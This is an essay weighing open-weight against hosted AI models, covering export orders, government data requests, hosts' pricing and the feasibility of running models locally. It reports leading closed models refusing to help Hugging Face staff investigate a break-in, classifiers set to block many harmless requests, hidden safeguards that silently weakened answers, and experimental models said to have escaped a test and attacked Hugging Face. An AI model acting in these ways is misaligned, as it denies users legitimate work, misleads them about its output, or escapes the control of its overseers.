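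The chairmen's rules would stop a government contractor from using a harmless Chinese model to sort invoices. Tiered release would allow that, but it would stop anyone from publishing a dangerous model, even one made by an American company.

### Can a rule reach a private computer?

Once someone has saved a model's weights on a laptop, a government would have to inspect the laptop to know they were there. None of the American measures described above includes such inspections. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* said that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. Prosecutors can still charge someone who uses a local model to break into a hospital's computers, because the break-in is a crime whatever tool he used, but they can do so only after the harm is done.

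Rules are easier to enforce against businesses, which sign contracts and have auditors and employees who may disclose violations. Even so, it can be hard to tell which model a business is using. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot, and the public learned this only when an independent developer worked it out. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it inside other products without disclosing its origin. To address this, the Senate's defence bill also covers models made from a banned one through retraining, distillation, quantisation or merging. Contractors who are careful about the law would comply, but others might go undetected for years.

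The government can also control the use of large models by making rules for hosts, since few people can run these models at home and most will use a host instead. Beam, an American open-weight model released in October, has 501 billion weights, which take up about 250 gigabytes even at four bits each. In 2025, the government discussed making hosts liable for breaches.

Such rules might push some users towards foreign hosts or smaller models on their own machines, where nobody in the United States would keep a record of misuse. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls an ability or only who can use it easily. That is a good question for any of these proposals, but answering it would require figures on how many users switch and to what, and people on both sides have mostly argued without such figures.

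The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, recommends enforceable controls on what models can do. For open-weight models, most of those controls have to work before the weights are published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export rules can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. The supply of advanced chips is one obvious candidate, since a developer needs many of them and only a few companies make them.

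The lack of control over laptops therefore matters more for some purposes than for others. Disclosure and procurement rules can do much to keep American companies from depending on Chinese suppliers, because those companies mostly obey the law. But keeping a dangerous model away from criminals requires stopping its developer from publishing it. The United States can stop American developers, but not Chinese ones, who make most of the best open models. China could stop them, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

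## Have AI hosts cut off, watched or overcharged their users?

If governments stop developers from publishing the most capable models, people will need a host to use them. How bad that is depends on how hosts behave. Advocates of user control accuse hosts of cutting users off, watching them, tampering with answers and overcharging. Most of these accusations are based on real cases, but a government or a court caused some of the best-known ones, and the right protection depends on who was responsible.

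### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a US government export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company switched off both models for every customer the same day. This was the first known American use of export controls on a particular AI model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

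Officials apparently believed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Stanciuc reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026) that a well-known figure had posted one on X two days earlier. Anthropic instead traced the order to the report by Amazon's researchers.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed the reason that same evening. The company complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood the technique as asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process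 set out in law. It warned that applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all new frontier releases.

In a fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic added that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Much weaker models could write the same code, so this adds little support to the government's case. But nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic. On the government's side, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Publishing the Amazon report and the government's own tests would largely settle the dispute, because outsiders could then try the same requests on weaker models.

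While Fable 5 was off, customers could still use Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, or go to a competitor. They couldn't get Fable 5 anywhere, because it was also unavailable on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. A company that had built Fable 5 into its own software had to find every call to the model and redirect it. Greenberg Traurig warned that switching might also require a new check against the company's own policies and its promises to customers. Few customers can have come to depend on the model in three days, but the same order against a model that businesses had used for a year would do far more damage.

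On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, though it came back to cloud platforms later. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 now blocked basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

The government caused this cut-off, but it affected many more people because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality. American customers lost a model that the order allowed them to use. A host with passport records for all its users could have kept serving them, but people who worry about surveillance would probably not see that as an improvement.

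Changing hosts would not have helped, since nobody else could offer Fable 5 without Anthropic's permission. If the weights had been open, the government could have given every American host the same order, but hosts abroad and people with their own copies could have kept running it. That would have protected users' access but defeated the purpose of the order. A second closed supplier would have given customers another good model, but the same government could have restricted that one too. DW reported that OpenAI also had to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

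The government had also cut off some of Anthropic's customers in February, this time because Anthropic had refused to supply the Pentagon with a model that lacked guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which barred the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products. A defence contractor that was happy with Claude lost it because of a dispute between its supplier and its biggest customer.

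### Models that users wanted to keep

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and brought it back for paying subscribers after they protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some people had grown attached to its manner, and others wanted more time to move their work. OpenAI removed it again on 13 February 2026, and no government required either removal.

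OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day and that newer models had taken over its best qualities. That is still 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. OpenAI also said that feedback from these users had directly shaped the personality of the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Less than four weeks later, on 11 March, it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT as well.

OpenAI itself chose to remove both models from ChatGPT, but they remained available through its API, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Users could still reach them by connecting another program and paying for each request. A program that the user chooses can preserve access in this way only as long as OpenAI keeps the API versions running, and no other host can take over when it stops. If the weights were open, any host with enough interested customers could keep the models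 available.

People agree that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but disagree about whether doing so was hostile. Companies have to drop old products at some point, and supporting a model in an app costs money. Knowing how much it would have cost to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT would help settle the question, because OpenAI was evidently still running the model for programmers.

### What hosts keep and who gets it

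A host can hand over or lose only the data it has stored. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule still applies to its latest Fable model, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2*. VKTR reported at the launch of Fable 5 that the rule also covers customers who use the model through another company. A business that objects to the rule can't avoid it by changing hosts and has to change models.

Governments are asking for these records more often. OpenAI distinguishes requests for account details, such as a name or payment information, from requests for content, which includes the user's messages and uploads and the model's answers. Content requests usually come as search warrants. The table gives the numbers from OpenAI's half-yearly reports and its *Trust & transparency*.

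| Period | Requests for account details | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Content requests rose elevenfold in eighteen months. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts. It disclosed data for only one of the ten emergency requests. In the same period, Anthropic received two content requests and complied with both. It also provided data for seven of the 20 requests for account details. These figures exclude American national-security requests, which companies may report only as a range. OpenAI's range for that half-year was 0 to 249.

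OpenAI counts more than a billion weekly users, so very few of them will ever have police reading their chats. The figures support Gladstein's claim, in his essay on open weights and freedom, that AI companies comply with government requests. They are less informative about his imaginary dissident, because OpenAI's report for late 2025 doesn't break the totals down by country. OpenAI's policy is to disclose data only in an emergency or under valid legal process that is consistent with international human-rights norms. A list of which governments asked, and which ones OpenAI refused, would show whether the policy protects dissidents. Governments prompt these disclosures, and a host in another country might be harder for a user's own government to reach. But a user who fears several governments is safer if no host has a readable copy of their chats.

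Private parties can also get at the records. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and on 13 May 2025 a judge in the case ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that the judge wanted to secure possible evidence before weighing the burden. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September, but it still had to keep most of what it had already set aside. A later agreement excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

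OpenAI fought the order and said that only a small legal and security team could see the stored data. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered people on the free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not customers on the Enterprise plan or those with zero-retention agreements, under which OpenAI stores nothing. For people on the covered plans, OpenAI kept chats even after they deleted them.

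The plaintiffs also asked to read users' chats. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, they first requested 1.4 billion, and the court eventually made OpenAI provide 20 million, after the company had tried to remove identifying details. In March 2026 the judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Moving to a rival might not have kept users' chats private, since OpenAI complains that the judge relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million of its own users' conversations in another case.

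OpenAI didn't want any of this, so calling it the hostile party would be unfair. The lawsuit still affected people who had nothing to do with it, because their chats were all in one company's storage. Logs that a host keeps for safety create the same risk. A court could in principle order Anthropic to preserve its 30 days of Fable records too, and customers have no zero-retention version to use instead.

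Intruders are another risk, because someone who breaks into a host could steal many customers' records at once, rather than the one person's records on a laptop.

### Refusals and hidden changes

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. When Hugging Face's staff tried to use AI to work out what the attackers had done, leading closed models refused to analyse the logs because their safeguards misclassified the investigation as hacking, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). The staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. Hrant Kostanyan, who wrote the article, has an obvious interest in the story because he works for Reflection, a company that develops open-weight models. The incident still reflects badly on closed models, since they refused to help the victims of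 an attack investigate it.

The hosts were responsible for these refusals, though they presumably didn't want to obstruct Hugging Face. Using another closed host didn't solve the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic now let vetted security teams apply for looser safeguards, which helps teams that apply in advance, but a team in the middle of an attack can't easily wait for approval. Reading the prompts and refusals would show whether the staff could have got help by wording their requests differently.

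Anthropic admits to blocking lawful requests on purpose. In its June account of the shutdown, it said it sets its classifiers to catch many requests it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It called this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in its general index to the weaker Opus 4.8, most of them science questions, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. That is a larger share than Anthropic reported for ordinary sessions, probably because the index contains more hard science than most people's chats. The later Opus 5 triggers the cybersecurity fallback less often than Fable 5 did, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

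With these refusals, the user at least gets a notice. The limits that Fable 5 had at launch on helping to build advanced AI were more troubling because they were secret in use. The programmer Willison (2026) preserved the original wording from Anthropic's launch document, which stated that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". It listed three possible methods:

- rewriting the user's prompt;
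- adding numbers to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction, known as a steering vector;
- retraining a small part of the model or a small add-on to it.

With any of these, the user would still have received an answer that appeared to come from Fable 5 at full strength.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguards would have affected about 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). They were probably heavier users than average, so the share may have been much lower. The policy made no difference to most customers, but it could have spoiled a good part of a week's work at a small AI lab without anyone there knowing why.

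In a message that Willison quotes, Anthropic told users that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while an invisible one can be narrower and block fewer innocent requests. The company then called this the wrong trade-off and reversed it, warning users that they might see more false alarms.

Anthropic has since revised its launch document, the *System Card* (2026). According to the change log, on 11 June it replaced the description of the hidden limits with one of a visible switch to an Opus model. In the apps, users see which model answered. Programmers using the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. In the revised document, Anthropic says the limits are there because it doesn't want to speed up other developers who may build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. However, one section heading refers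 to the original version as "competitive use safeguards", and Anthropic's terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models. The limits served both safety and Anthropic's commercial interests, and the documents don't show how much each motive mattered.

Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic let itself use its top model for frontier AI research while sabotaging others who tried, Goldman reported. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Goldman also noted that earlier in 2026 Anthropic had quietly changed its programming tool, Claude Code, in ways developers said made it worse.

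This is the best-documented case of a host acting against its users, and the host alone was responsible. The documents prove that Anthropic had the policy, but they don't show how bad the weakened answers were or how often the system limited the wrong users. Outside testers would need to send the same requests to Fable 5 with the limits on and off to find out. Without such access, users of closed models have to rely on the host to admit what it has done, as Anthropic did.

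Open weights make hidden changes easier to catch, even for users who never run a model at home. A customer who suspects that a host has weakened an open model can send the same prompts to a second host, or pay somebody to run the published weights, and compare a few hundred answers. The comparison needs some care, because differences could also have innocent causes such as quantisation. It also can't detect anything the developer trained into the weights, such as political restrictions, because every copy has them.

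### What customers pay

The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in a 2025 report, which Kostanyan cites, that three providers handle about 88% of the AI requests that American companies send through APIs for live products. The estimate leaves out consumers, other countries, and models that companies run on their own machines, so open models may have a larger share of total use than the remaining 12% suggests.

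Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding up the results. The three shares aren't given separately, but the sum is smallest if they are equal, so it must be at least

3 × (88 ÷ 3)² ≈ 2,580.

Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800. High concentration makes overcharging easier but doesn't prove that it happens, since three big firms can still compete hard.

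At launch, Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, according to Fortune (2026). Customers paid $10 for every million tokens they sent and $50 for every million the model wrote. Opus 4.8 stayed on sale, so this wasn't an ordinary price rise. Subscribers had more reason to complain, because when Fable 5 returned in July, their plans included it only for a limited period, after which they had to buy credits to use it. Anthropic extended the period to 12 July after complaints. In September it released Fable 5.1 and cut costs for some users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). These changes don't form a trend, and they don't look like a company steadily charging more to customers who can't easily leave.

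Suppose a law firm with thirty staff uses Fable 5 through the API at its launch price. Each person makes 25 requests a day for 250 days a year, and a typical request contains 4,000 tokens of documents and instructions and gets an 800-token answer. The input costs four cents and so does the output. The firm makes 187,500 requests a year and pays

187,500 × $0.08 = $15,000.

According to Mozilla, the best open model in September cost 60% as much as the leading closed model. At that ratio, the firm could pay a host of the open model $9,000 and save $6,000 a year. Whether the extra $6,000 is an overcharge depends on how much more the better model is worth to the firm. If it saves each member of staff one hour a year, and the firm values an hour at $200, the extra quality is worth $6,000 and the price is fair.

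Suppose instead that the firm would be just as happy with the open model, but switching would cost it $60,000 in rewritten tools and retraining. It would save only $18,000 over three years, so it stays with Fable 5. This is lock-in on a small scale. If the firm starts using agents that consume ten times as many tokens, it would save $180,000 over three years, and switching would clearly be worth the cost. The break-even point is a little over three times the original use.

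Open-weight hosting therefore limits what closed hosts can charge much more for their heaviest customers than for light ones. It limits prices even for customers who never leave, as long as the host believes they might. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that, across the whole market, open models don't have to win market share to set the price. Any company with the right machines can rent out a good open model, and competition between such companies should push its price towards the cost of running it. The developer of a closed model can charge more than that only because its model is better or because switching is troublesome.

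Anthropic's finances fit this picture fairly well. Patience reports that the company told prospective investors it had an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter of 2026. If that margin applied to the law firm's bill, about $1,650 of the $15,000 would be profit. Without that profit, the price would be $13,350, still well above the open model's. Most of the difference would then be Anthropic's costs, which would be surprising if the company were profiting mainly from customers who can't leave. The margin isn't decisive, because those costs probably include training the next models, so the profit on answering today's requests could be much higher. "Adjusted" also means that the company has left some expenses out.

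Averages can also hide unequal treatment. About a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from two customers, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Patience cites. Customers that big can bargain over price, but a thirty-person law firm's only protection is the option to leave.

Overcharging would be the host's own decision, so switching to another host is usually enough of a remedy, as long as the new host offers an open model that is good enough for the job. Buying Claude through Amazon or Google gives the customer much less leverage, since Anthropic still controls the supply. The best evidence on whether hosts overcharge would be several years of invoices showing what old and new customers pay for the same model and the same amount of use. If hosts exploit lock-in, the old customers should be paying more.

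## Can people run capable models themselves?

A customer can threaten to leave an expensive host only if she has an alternative. One is to run a model on her own computer, where nobody can raise the price or close her account. But the model has to fit in the computer's memory, answer at a bearable speed and be good enough for her work. Simple arithmetic shows whether it will fit and roughly how fast it can run, but it is much harder to find out whether it is good enough.

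### Memory and speed

A computer has to hold a model's weights in memory to run it at a useful speed. Since a byte is eight bits, the space they take up in bytes is

memory = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8.

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each. At that precision, a model with 27 billion weights needs 54 GB of memory, which is more than most personal computers have. Quantising the weights to four bits each cuts this to 13.5 GB, which fits on a graphics card with 24 GB. The software uses some of the remaining memory to store intermediate results for every token in the conversation, so a long document needs more memory than a short question.

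Quantisation reduces a model's quality, but perhaps not by much. Meta used it to shrink Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion weights, from about 55 GB to under 20 GB. According to SiliconANGLE, Meta found "minimal to no degradation on agentic tasks", though it was testing its own product.

To produce a token, the processor has to read from memory every weight that the model uses for it. Raffel, who proposed a small model for each person, points out that when a computer serves only one user, this reading is the main limit on speed. The calculations take less time. The ceiling is therefore

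tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token,

where bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read from memory in a second. Nvidia's RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, has 384 data lines that each carry 19.5 billion bits a second, which comes to 384 × 19.5 ÷ 8 = 936 GB a second. With the 13.5 GB model, the card can produce at most 936 ÷ 13.5 ≈ 69 tokens a second. A 300-word reply would take about six seconds. At eight bits, which would preserve more quality, the weights would take up 27 GB and no longer fit on the card.

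Some models run faster than this calculation suggests because they don't use all their weights for every token. *A six-year-old NVIDIA RTX 3090* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports 144 tokens a second from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a single card. If the card had to read all 21 billion weights at four bits each for every token, it couldn't exceed 89 tokens a second. But gpt-oss-20b is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only a few of its many parts for each token, in this case about 3.6 billion weights. Such a model still needs enough memory for all its weights, because the next token may need different parts.

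Muse Glimmer also runs faster by using a small "drafter" model to predict the next few tokens. The large model can then check several of them in a single pass through its weights, so the computer reads the weights less often.

### Machines for the largest open models

Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026, calling it the most capable American open-weight model so far. It has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. At four bits, the weights need

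816 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 408 GB,

or about seventeen RTX 3090s' worth of memory. At eight bits they need 816 GB. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), two Apple Mac Studios with 512 GB each can hold the whole model. Meta had it fix bugs and add features to an iPhone app on these machines, and pick out the best moments in video footage, without using a data centre.

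Moonshot's Kimi models are bigger still. Kimi K3, from July, has 2.8 trillion weights. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a further-trained version of the same size. The table applies the two formulas to three models at four bits. The Mac Studio figures use Meta's bandwidth figure of 1.2 terabytes a second and assume that linked machines take turns on each token. If they worked at the same time, the ceilings would be higher.

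| Model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Memory for the weights | Speed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 69 tokens a second on an RTX 3090 |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 42 billion | 408 GB | 57 tokens a second on a Mac Studio |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,400 GB | 23 tokens a second on three Mac Studios |

Moonshot's own service runs Kimi K3.1 Pro at about 77 tokens a second, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. So a person who managed to get three of these machines would still wait more than three times as long for an answer as Moonshot's customers do.

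Meta's announcement omits the price of two Mac Studios. *Just say no to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Lee, 2026), a security engineer's argument for open models, describes even one Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory as something a reader might "one day" manage to get. Individuals can now run a very large model at home, which was hardly possible before, but few of them will.

### Two years with two graphics cards

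Thomas Hegghammer, an academic who works with jihadist propaganda, turned to local models because he needed to process sensitive material, hoped to save money and wanted to train models for specialised jobs. In 2024 he spent £1,500 on two used RTX 3090s, which gave him 48 GB of graphics memory. In *Are local LLMs worth it?* (October 2026), he called the effort "a bit of a failure".

The hardware worked well enough. The best model he could run at a decent speed was Qwen 3.8 27B, which gave him more than 50 tokens a second. The maximum by the formula is 69 if he stored it at four bits. He thought the model was stronger than any ChatGPT model from before 2025 and estimated that it could do about 70% of the tasks for which he used agents. But it took about 30 seconds to start, and he couldn't always tell in advance whether it could do a task, which put him off using it when the work was important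 and he was short of time.

His hesitation makes sense even if the 70% is right. Suppose a hosted model takes h minutes to do a job, including the time the user spends checking it. A local attempt takes l minutes, also with checking, and succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the user has to start again with the hosted model. Trying the local model first saves time only when

l + (1 − p) × h < h, or l < p × h.

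If the hosted model takes ten minutes to do a job and the local model has a 0.7 chance of succeeding, trying the local model first saves time on average only if the attempt takes less than seven minutes. A slower model whose work needs more careful checking will often take longer than that. Trying it first makes more sense when it is almost certain to succeed. Hegghammer still uses his local model to find broken links and formatting errors in 3,000 files of personal notes, because he knows it won't fail at that.

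More memory would have cost him several thousand pounds. Running Kimi K3 or Z.ai's GLM-5.3 would have required what he calls a little data centre, costing £30,000 to £40,000. Meanwhile, companies that rent out computing had begun to offer these same models cheaply. He now sends almost everything to TensorX, a European host that promises not to store chats. If its models do poorly on a task, he uses one of OpenAI's best, but he needs to do that less and less.

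He mostly uses a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which costs $0.26 per task on Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with $7.63 for Claude Fable. The difference is smaller between some other models. When Kimi K3 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it cost $0.94 per task, almost as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04.

Hegghammer concludes that society should put its effort into private hosting instead of home hardware. He compares this to building a solar farm, which is more efficient than putting panels on every roof, and worries that only the rich could afford privacy if it required owning the machine. The way models run supports him on efficiency. His card reads 13.5 GB to produce one token for one person. A host can use the same reading to produce the next token for many customers at once, because they all need the same weights. With 50 customers, the ceiling would rise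 from 69 tokens a second to

69 × 50 = 3,450,

although the calculations or the memory for 50 conversations might become the limit before then. A host's card can also work all night, while a card at home is idle for most of the day.

His trial is one man's experience, and the 70% is his guess. He also says that OpenAI and Anthropic train on users' data but doesn't mention that users can opt out, which makes the private host look better by comparison than it should. But he had the money, skill and motive to make local models work, so his disappointment carries more weight than that of someone who gave up quickly.

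### A satisfied user

In *Local AI Only?* (2026), a programmer who writes as darkink describes cancelling an unused Claude subscription and being happier running models on a MacBook Pro. The laptop has 48 GB of memory, which is enough for models that take up 25 to 35 GB. The models work without an internet connection, so darkink can use them in a coffee shop without trusting the Wi-Fi, and nobody else can record the questions.

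The two trials differ mostly in what each person uses the model for. Hegghammer wants an agent to finish whole tasks. darkink tackles a problem alone first and then uses the model to fill gaps, believing that developers who hand everything to agents stop understanding the work. A model that fails three times in ten is much less of a nuisance to someone who reads every line anyway. darkink still keeps $20 with a company that hosts open models, for jobs that need more power, but had spent less than a dollar of it after several weeks.

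These small models can also do surprising things. Researchers reported that frontier models could read another model's raw weights and work out what that model did. Willison tried one of their examples on a laptop with Qwen 3.8 27B, the model Hegghammer found too uncertain, and it worked there too.

Neither of these users makes a strong case that local models save money. darkink calls economics a weak argument for them and lists prices from about $1,300 for a graphics card with 32 GB to $2,900 for a Mac mini and around $8,500 for Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small computer built for AI. Hosts charge between $1.50 and $4.50 per million tokens for some open models. At the higher price, the $1,300 card costs as much as

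1,300 ÷ 4.50 ≈ 289 million tokens.

Someone generating 100,000 tokens a day would need almost eight years to use that many, and electricity would delay the saving further. A business running the card day and night at 69 tokens a second would use them in about seven weeks. For most individuals, then, the question is how much they are willing to pay for independence, as August (2026) puts it in *Local LLMs Can Work Better Than Claude, At Least For Some*, though those who already own a suitable laptop pay very little.

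### How far behind?

By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight model of any size lags the best closed one by an average of four months. On the index Epoch AI uses, which combines the results of many tests, the gap was 8 points, about as much as OpenAI's models improved between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The gap between open and closed models can seem smaller in months than in benchmark points. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a closed model first reached the open model's score. In June, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, matching GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, so a customer choosing between it and GLM-5.2 that week faced a nine-point difference despite the short lag.

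A month later, Kimi K3 nearly closed the gap. It scored 57 and came third, three points behind the leader, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). In October Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 and came fourth. The lower score probably doesn't mean the newer model was worse, because Artificial Analysis keeps revising the index. The October version combined ten tests, including scientific programming, work in a computer's command line and very hard exam questions. By December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 or 12 points behind the leading closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Because the index changed, it's hard to say how much the gap really grew.

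The lag is longer for some skills. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for hacking and other security work. It was about seven months on a test in which models reason about furniture assembly from photos of half-built IKEA pieces. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that Britain's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills.

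Open models also lag further behind on tests whose questions are private. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can train for public tests, sometimes by accident when the questions turn up in training data. A user's own work is more like a private test because no developer has seen it, so the longer estimate may better predict the lag she will notice.

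Some people who use the best open models every day barely notice a gap between them and closed models. Lee thinks GLM-5.3 is about as good as Claude Opus 5.5 for writing software, but admits this is an impression, and says a four-month gap is nothing. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's business grow. They say nobody did any valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that caused excitement in January 2025.

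These figures are for models that need a data centre or an unusually powerful desktop setup. Models that fit an ordinary computer are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from six to twelve months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests.

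More recent scores suggest a similar lag. In August 2026, Muse Glimmer scored 35 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the slightly smaller Qwen3.6 27B scored 38. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) puts both level with Kimi K2.5, an open model from January with a trillion weights. So a model that runs on one graphics card was about six months behind the giant open models. If those were four months behind the closed ones, the one-card model was about ten months behind the frontier. The gap looks worse in points, since Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.2 scored 57 in the same comparison.

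A lag of ten months also means that by next autumn a good laptop should run something like today's best closed model. Raffel expects local models to be good enough for most kinds of work soon, whether or not the gap closes. This could well be right for jobs that stay the same, such as summarising a lease. It is less clear for competitive jobs, because a lawyer whose opponent uses a better model may not be satisfied with last year's. The hardware may not get cheaper either. darkink found a current-generation 32 GB Nvidia card on sale for $3,700.

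### Choosing among hosts

People who can't run a large open model themselves can pay a company to run it for them. On the day Meta released Muse Spark Open, customers could use it through seven services, including Groq, Nebius and Together AI. If one service closes a customer's account or raises its price, she can use the same model through another.

But having a choice doesn't in itself give her more privacy, because every ordinary host can read what she sends. Some hosts promise zero data retention. If they keep that promise, there will be no old chats for a thief to steal or a court to demand. The host could still read a request while processing it, or break its promise. The Almost Timely News newsletter *How To Get Started with Hosted Open Weights AI* (2026) recommends such hosts for commercially sensitive material but local models for anything truly confidential.

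A customer also needs to be careful about which program she uses to reach the model. Lee praises Z.ai's models but advises against opening an account with the company. Its coding tool, ZCode, had been silently uploading users' source code to Alibaba's cloud. A programmer who ran Z.ai's GLM-5.3 through another host, with a different tool, would have avoided this.

Being able to choose among hosts gives little protection against a government that can give them all the same order. If her internet connection fails, she can't use any of the seven services, while darkink's laptop keeps working.

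### Sealing the data from the host

Maple's sealed hardware is an example of confidential computing. The processor encrypts the memory of the sealed area, called a secure enclave, so the owner of the machine sees only scrambled data. The customer's program uses a process called remote attestation to check that it is connected to a real enclave and not to an ordinary server.

The chip uses a secret key from the factory to sign a short message containing a fingerprint of the software in the enclave. The customer's program checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of software that outsiders have been able to inspect. If the signature is valid and the fingerprints match, the program encrypts the request so that only the enclave can open it. If somebody altered the software to keep copies of chats, the fingerprint would change and the program would not send anything.

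This protects the customer from a curious employee, a thief who copies the server's disk and a court order to hand over chats, since the host has nothing readable to give. Unlike a promise of zero retention, it protects the customer even if the host is dishonest. It also works with models far too big to run at home. Maple, the $20-a-month service, offers Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3.

The customer still has to trust the company that made the chip and the people who checked the software. A flaw in the processor or an attacker with physical access to the machine could expose her chats. Lee says enclaves "aren't perfect" but considers them much better than letting the host see everything. The encryption doesn't hide that the customer has an account, when she uses it or how she paid. Maple accepts Bitcoin, which can hide her name if she is careful about how she gets and spends it. If the model searches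 the web for her, the query leaves the enclave.

A host using sealed hardware can't read her chats, but it can still close her account, drop the model, raise the price or go bankrupt. She could move to another sealed host, but fewer of them are independent than it seems. According to Lee, Maple runs its models through Tinfoil, which also sells the same kind of service directly. If Tinfoil failed, customers of both could lose access on the same day.

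People who mainly fear losing access therefore need a copy of a model's weights and a machine that can run them. This model can be a backup to the one they use every day. A 20 GB file on a laptop costs nothing to keep, and during a shutdown like the one that made Fable 5 unavailable for nineteen days, a model that can do most of their work is far better than none.

### What would show whether the gap matters

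Most measurements of the gap use problems that researchers chose for their difficulty. Few people need a model to pass a physics exam, so the scores may exaggerate the difference an ordinary user would notice. They may also understate it, since a test question is usually clearer than a request from a busy person.

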